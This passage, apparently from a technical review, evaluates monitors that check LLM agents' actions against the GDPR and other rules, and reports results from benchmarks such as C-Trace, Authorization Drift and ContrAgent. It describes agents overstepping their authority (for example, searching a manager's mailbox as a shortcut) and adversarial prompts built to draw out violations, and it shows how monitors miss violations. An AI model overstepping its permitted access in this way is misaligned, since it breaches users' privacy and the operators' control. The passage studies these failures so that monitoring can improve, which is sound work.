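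They also estimated how much of HIPAA a program could check. The law has 84 clauses on sending health information. The program could settle every basic statement in 17 of them and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. In the other 43, people would have to settle more than 20% of the statements.

An auditor can leave a question open, but a live monitor has to allow or block each email. If Ana may have opted in by phone but the call centre's log hasn't arrived, the shop should block the email until the log arrives.

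### The log is personal data too

Closing these gaps means keeping more information about people. Lu, Miklau and Immerman (2012) warn in *Auditing a database under retention policies* that an accurate audit log can seriously threaten privacy, and that limits on retention conflict with accurate auditing. A full trace of the shop's agent could show what Ana bought and what she wrote about her foot operation long after the shop had deleted her account. The GDPR's rules on storage, access and erasure also apply to that trace.

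The shop can reduce the problem by deciding for each rule what to keep. The one-year and 90-day periods below are examples that the shop would have to justify.

| What the shop wants to check | What it keeps | When it deletes this |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before marketing emails | Customer code, purpose, times of opt-in and withdrawal, version of the form | When it no longer needs to prove that past emails were lawful |
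| Erasure within 30 days | Customer code, record number, dates of request and deletion | One year after the deletion |
| No use of erased records | A random record number | When no backup or other copy of the record remains |
| At most three order lookups per refund | A counter | When the refund is finished |
| Whether each lookup was necessary | Full tool calls and messages | After 90 days |

The customer code is a pseudonym. The formulas for consent and erasure depend only on whether two entries concern the same person, so replacing "Ana" with "K7" throughout the log doesn't change any verdict. The code has to stay the same over the whole past period that the rule covers. If the shop issued new codes every month, the monitor couldn't connect Ana's withdrawal in March with an email in April.

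The shop should generate the codes randomly or with a secret key, and store the table of codes or the key away from the log. If it applied an ordinary hash function to email addresses instead, anyone with a list of addresses could calculate the same codes and find the matches. Staff who review the log see only K7, and if they find a violation, a smaller group can identify Ana. Data that the shop can link back to her are still personal data under Recital 26 of the GDPR, so the deletion dates still matter.

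The shop can also log the names of fields instead of their contents. If it logs that the agent sent "email address, order number, date of birth" to the refund tool, it can detect data outside the permitted list. But to replay the refund without the date of birth, or to check whether a message to Ana contained the file she had requested, the shop needs the contents, which it could encrypt and store separately for the 90 days. Any question about the contents that is still open on day 91 will probably stay undecided, so the shop has to schedule its reviews before then.

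## What tests on AI agents show

A monitor that keeps a record of earlier events takes more work to build and supply with data than a filter that checks one message at a time. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how many violations the filter would miss, which researchers can measure by running both on the same dialogues.

### C-Trace and two filters without memory

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace, their monitor for consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and erasure, on four agents. Three work for a shop, an airline and a clinic, and the fourth opens accounts for a bank. All four run on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and do what the user asks without refusing, so their violation rates don't show how often ordinary agents break the law.

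Kahani and colleagues tested each agent in 400 adversarial dialogues, 100 for each rule. Half were rewordings of a few requests for something unlawful, and half began with text from public collections of adversarial prompts. They recorded each agent's actions once and replayed them under each filter, so every filter checked the same actions.

The tests compared C-Trace with two memoryless filters. A keyword filter blocked any call that contained payment details, a date of birth, a government ID number or health data. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for recognising personal data, blocked messages and calls in which it detected highly sensitive items such as passport numbers. The table shows how often a violation got through on the shop's agent. The first figure in each cell is for reworded requests and the second for the public collections.

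| Violation | No monitor | Keyword filter | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing without consent | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| Undeclared purpose | 40% / 78% | 38% / 78% | 20% / 78% | 0% / 0% |
| Excess data | 80% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 24% / 6% | 0% / 0% |
| Disclosure after erasure | 4% / 96% | 4% / 90% | 4% / 96% | 0% / 0% |

Memory explains only part of the gap, because the filters also lacked the shop's policy. C-Trace catches undeclared purposes by checking each call's purpose against a list, and a memoryless filter with the same list could do the same. The keyword filter has no memory, but it stopped all the excess data because the shop never needs the kinds of data on the filter's list. On the bank's agent, the same filter blocked at least 98% of lawful dialogues, since a bank has to ask new customers for identification.

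A second experiment gives a better measure of what memory adds. Kahani and colleagues switched off C-Trace's rules one at a time, and the table shows how often the violation each rule covers got through when that rule was off.

| Agent | No consent rule | No purpose rule | No excess-data rule | No erasure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 100% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| Airline | 68% | 1% | 89% | 28% |
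| Clinic | 0% | 19% | 85% | 40% |
| Bank | 100% | 9% | 41% | 0% |

Only the consent and erasure rules need memory. Without the consent rule, at least 68% of the consent dialogues led to a violation on three of the agents. Without the erasure rule, 28% to 47% of the erasure dialogues led to a violation on three agents. Where the table shows zero, another rule caught the same violations. For example, nobody consents to a purpose that the shop never declared, so the consent rule also stops most undeclared purposes.

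### Why C-Trace let nothing through

C-Trace's perfect score follows largely from the design of the test. A separate program decides whether a violation got through. For consent, C-Trace blocks a marketing call if the trace contains no earlier consent, and the separate program uses the same condition to identify violations in the same events, though the two share no code for this. Kahani and colleagues say that C-Trace detects every violation "by construction" when it reads events perfectly.

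The researchers also wrote the rules in two other languages, including the temporal logic MFOTL, and every version gave the same verdicts on hundreds of traces. This is good evidence that the software follows the rules as written, but it doesn't show that the rules match the GDPR.

To test that, Kahani and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the text of the GDPR articles and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. It agreed with the separate program on 88% of them: all the erasure violations, 99% of those on excess data, 91% on purpose and 71% on consent. They attribute the disagreements on consent to real uncertainty about when a use of the support channel requires it. Memory also made the largest difference on consent, so part of that gain depends on a debatable reading of the law. GPT-4o mini also ran the agents, and no lawyer checked its judgments.

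C-Trace also has to detect personal data in messages and calls. Kahani and colleagues simulated errors by making it miss each kind of data in an event with a fixed probability. In separate runs, they made it detect data that weren't there, which can lead it to block lawful dialogues. The ranges cover all four agents, and the first four rows count only dialogues in which the agent committed the violation.

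| Result | 10% errors | 25% errors | 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent violations missed | 5–10% | 12–28% | 37–53% |
| Purpose violations missed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Excess-data violations missed | 2–3% | 8–24% | 20–45% |
| Erasure violations missed | 0–12% | 12–33% | 16–60% |
| Lawful dialogues flagged | 0–16% | 0–24% | 0–54% |

The consent rule applies only to events that carry personal data. If C-Trace fails to detect the email address in a marketing call, it doesn't check for consent at all, however good its memory is. C-Trace caught every purpose violation because it takes the purpose from the policy and the request, which the simulated errors did not affect.

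An error rate of 10%, which Kahani and colleagues call realistic, may be optimistic. The standard classifier in ToolMinimize, the tool that trims excess data from calls, missed at least 30% in every category. Real errors are also systematic. A classifier that can't recognise addresses from one country will fail the same customers every time.

### Pairs of runs that end the same way

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests memory more directly with 100 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair end with the same action, but only one breaks company policy. In one pair, an agent submits a review form to a marketing partner. The form in the compliant run contains only group statistics, while the other combines details that identify customers with their purchase histories.

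A GPT-4o mini check of only the final action detected 9% of the violations. An auditor using the same model first worked out the relevant facts from the earlier steps, such as what the form contained and who would receive it. The auditor detected 96% of the violations and passed 94% of the lawful runs.

A filter that applied fixed rules to the earlier steps, without working out those facts, still missed 92% of the violations, so access to the history wasn't enough by itself. GuardAgent, a more capable guard that reasons about the run, missed 39%. A monitor with a table of current consents avoids this difficulty because someone has already decided which facts to store and how each event changes them.

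The 9% figure partly reflects the design, since Cong and colleagues chose cases in which the final action looks harmless. It confirms that a memoryless check can't tell such runs apart, but not that they are common. Four weeks of logs from a real company's marketing agent give a better idea of how common they are. In those logs, the auditor's detection rate was 49 percentage points higher than the action-only check's, compared with 87 points higher in the designed pairs. The auditor agreed closely with human labels on the designed runs, though it may share blind spots with other language models.

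A monitor with the right facts can also reach the wrong verdict. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a monitor called Sentinel had complete information about the simulated company. It wrongly flagged only five of 599 runs, but missed 37 violations that human reviewers had found.

### Scoring one call or a whole run

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent's single calls rather than whole trajectories. The researchers wrote 60 ordinary requests, which a model expanded to 600, in six areas of EU law, including data protection, copyright and discrimination. An agent can carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. The benchmark compares the arguments in the agent's first function calls with a list of unlawful values, each supported by a citation.

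Of the seven models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, acting lawfully in 55.3% of trials, and Qwen3 14B did worst, at 38.1%. Putting the relevant legislation in Gemini's instructions made almost no difference. These models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the method.

Scoring fixed values makes the results easy to reproduce. But the benchmark can't detect a violation that takes several calls, such as looking up forty old orders. It also discards any trial in which the agent doesn't make the expected call, so it would miss an agent that did nothing when the law required it to delete a file. In the worst-affected category, only about 30% of the trials remained.

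Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, score whole runs. Their benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. For instance, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background. Scoring whole runs can catch violations that occur after the first turn. Agents tended to collect excess data in the first half of a run and more often went beyond the task itself in the second half.

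The scoring counts a run as a violation if any one call matches an entry on a prepared list of forbidden calls, whatever came before it. In monitoring terms, this is a memoryless check applied to every call. It can't represent a call that becomes lawful after approval or a limit on the number of lookups, and it doesn't count a missing action as a violation. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it also misses forbidden calls that nobody listed.

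Their results show why a violation rate needs a measure of task success beside it:

| Model | Finished the task | Exceeded its authority | Finished without doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Mistral's Ministral 3 14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest violation rate, but it rarely finished a task. The tasks contain deliberate temptations, so the violation rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one model found a permitted way to finish, but in a human audit of 20 tasks, the permitted route was judged feasible in only 70%.

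A language model linked 2,525 of the 3,911 listed shortcuts to legal provisions, most often to the GDPR's rule on data minimisation. Cao and colleagues say these links don't establish that an agent broke the law.

MAC-Bench, a newer benchmark from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), comes closer to a full compliance test. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, they had an AI agent extract 847 rules from the GDPR, the EU AI Act, a Chinese privacy law and several security standards. An auditor checks the complete trace, so it can also find omissions such as skipped encryption.

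When a request combined urgency with an appeal to authority, GPT-5 finished 98.2% of the tasks, but its compliance score was 35.2%. That score is an average over the applicable rules, weighted by severity, so it isn't the share of runs that were fully lawful. The auditor can be a set of fixed checks or a language model. Anyone combining results from the two should say which rules each one judged, because a language model can misread a trace that a fixed check would read correctly.

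### Blocking a call without losing the task

C-Trace's replayed dialogues don't show what an agent does after the monitor blocks it. The agent might find a permitted route, give up or try the same action again. Two other systems ran live, so their effect on task success can be measured.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. One of its rules requires a shop's agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. Agent-C works as follows:

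1. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns the order.
2. A solver checks whether any continuation of the run could still follow all the rules.
3. If none could, Agent-C makes the model write a different call. With open models it can go back and change a single argument, while with closed ones it has to ask again.
4. If the model still hasn't produced a permitted call after a set number of tries, Agent-C returns an error.

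The tests used simulated customers and covered 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Agent-C, every agent followed all the encoded rules in every run. Agent-C, like C-Trace, guarantees this by design, and Kamath and colleagues prove it. The effect on completed tasks is more informative. In the last two columns, a task counts only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Followed all rules, no monitor | Finished within the rules, no monitor | Finished within the rules, Agent-C |
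|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Agents sometimes found a permitted route after Agent-C rejected their first choice. But the definition of success also favours Agent-C, because it counts a task as a failure if an unmonitored agent broke a rule to finish it. The table therefore doesn't show that agents finished more tasks overall. With Qwen3-32B, the average task took 480 seconds instead of 333.

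*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) avoids this problem by testing permitted and forbidden tasks separately. Its system, ContrAgent, turns each rule into a contract that states what the agent may assume about its surroundings and what it must then do. ContrAgent updates every contract after each action. It blocks any call that would break a contract and returns the reason to the agent, for example that the agent must check the refund policy first.

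The live test had 280 customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

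The second model stopped as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also prevented most of the permitted ones. A test that counted only violations would have rated the two equally. Written instructions became less effective as policies grew, and with ten or more rules, the instructed agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks.

ContrAgent did less well on recorded runs by agents built on 23 different models, catching about 75% of the 5,435 runs that broke the rules. Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all the misses to gaps in their rule library, because correcting the most important error in reading events raised the catch rate by only 0.3 percentage points. For every model, at least 74% of the catches came from rules about values and thresholds. Some of those rules, such as a maximum amount for one payment, can be checked without memory, so the overall catch rate overstates what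 memory adds.

Rules about what an agent may do next can't prevent some mistakes. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate that blocks airline bookings and cancellations the customer isn't eligible for. With the model Qwen3-235B, the gate raised task success from 39% to 54% and cut the share of runs with wrongful changes from 54% to 35%. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, would have triggered the gate in only 7 of 200 runs. That model's typical error was entering the wrong flight or passenger in a booking the customer was entitled to make.

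### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of a compliance monitor should report violations separately for each kind of rule, because a single total can make a formatting habit look like a complete failure to comply. Xiao and colleagues also used ContrAgent to score recorded customer-service runs, in which each agent tried every task four times. Claude 3.7 reached the correct result on all four tries in 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the field, but never without breaking a rule. Almost all of this failure to comply came from one rule, which banned writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the model got 19% to 59% of the tasks right on all four tries with no violation.

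A report on a legal monitor should at least separate rules that need no memory, rules that depend on earlier events, duties to act, and limits on totals. Duties need their own test cases because a monitor that ignores every failure to delete data as required could still get a perfect score on a benchmark made only of forbidden actions.

The number of wrongly blocked lawful actions matters just as much. If the shop's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them unlawful, a monitor that catches 19 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful actions will block about 100 lawful actions a day. Roughly five of every six blocks would then be mistakes. Small tests can't rule out an error rate like this. C-Trace blocked none of 100 lawful dialogues on each agent, but a monitor that wrongly blocked 2% of such dialogues would still get that result about one time in eight.

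The lawful test cases should include some that look suspicious. Kahani and colleagues did this with customers who volunteer sensitive details, and Cong and colleagues did it with their matched runs. An evaluation should also record whether the agent finished its task after a block. *AgentLTL* (2026) separates several effects by running the same tasks three ways: with scoring only at the end, with a warning that the agent can override by repeating the call, and with blocks that end the run after repeated violations.

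C-Trace needs about two microseconds of computing time per event, but this doesn't measure how long a violation goes unnoticed. If a duty has no deadline, for example, ContrAgent can report it as missed only when the session ends. For each violation, an evaluation should report how much time and how many events passed between the violation becoming certain and the monitor reporting it, and whether the action had already taken effect. Testing a 30-day duty requires a simulated clock, because a customer's chat lasts only a few minutes.

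Finally, legal experts should judge a sample of the runs without seeing the monitor's verdicts. The plain rate of agreement can mislead when violations are rare. Suppose two lawyers review 200 actions and each finds ten unlawful, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 95% of the actions, yet on only a third of those that at least one of them found unlawful. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

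κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Here pₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so κ is about 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

The evaluation should give this figure for the two lawyers as well as for the monitor and each lawyer. If the lawyers disagree about what counts as consent, a monitor can't match both. The lawyers should also review runs the monitor passed, because the violations it missed are among those.
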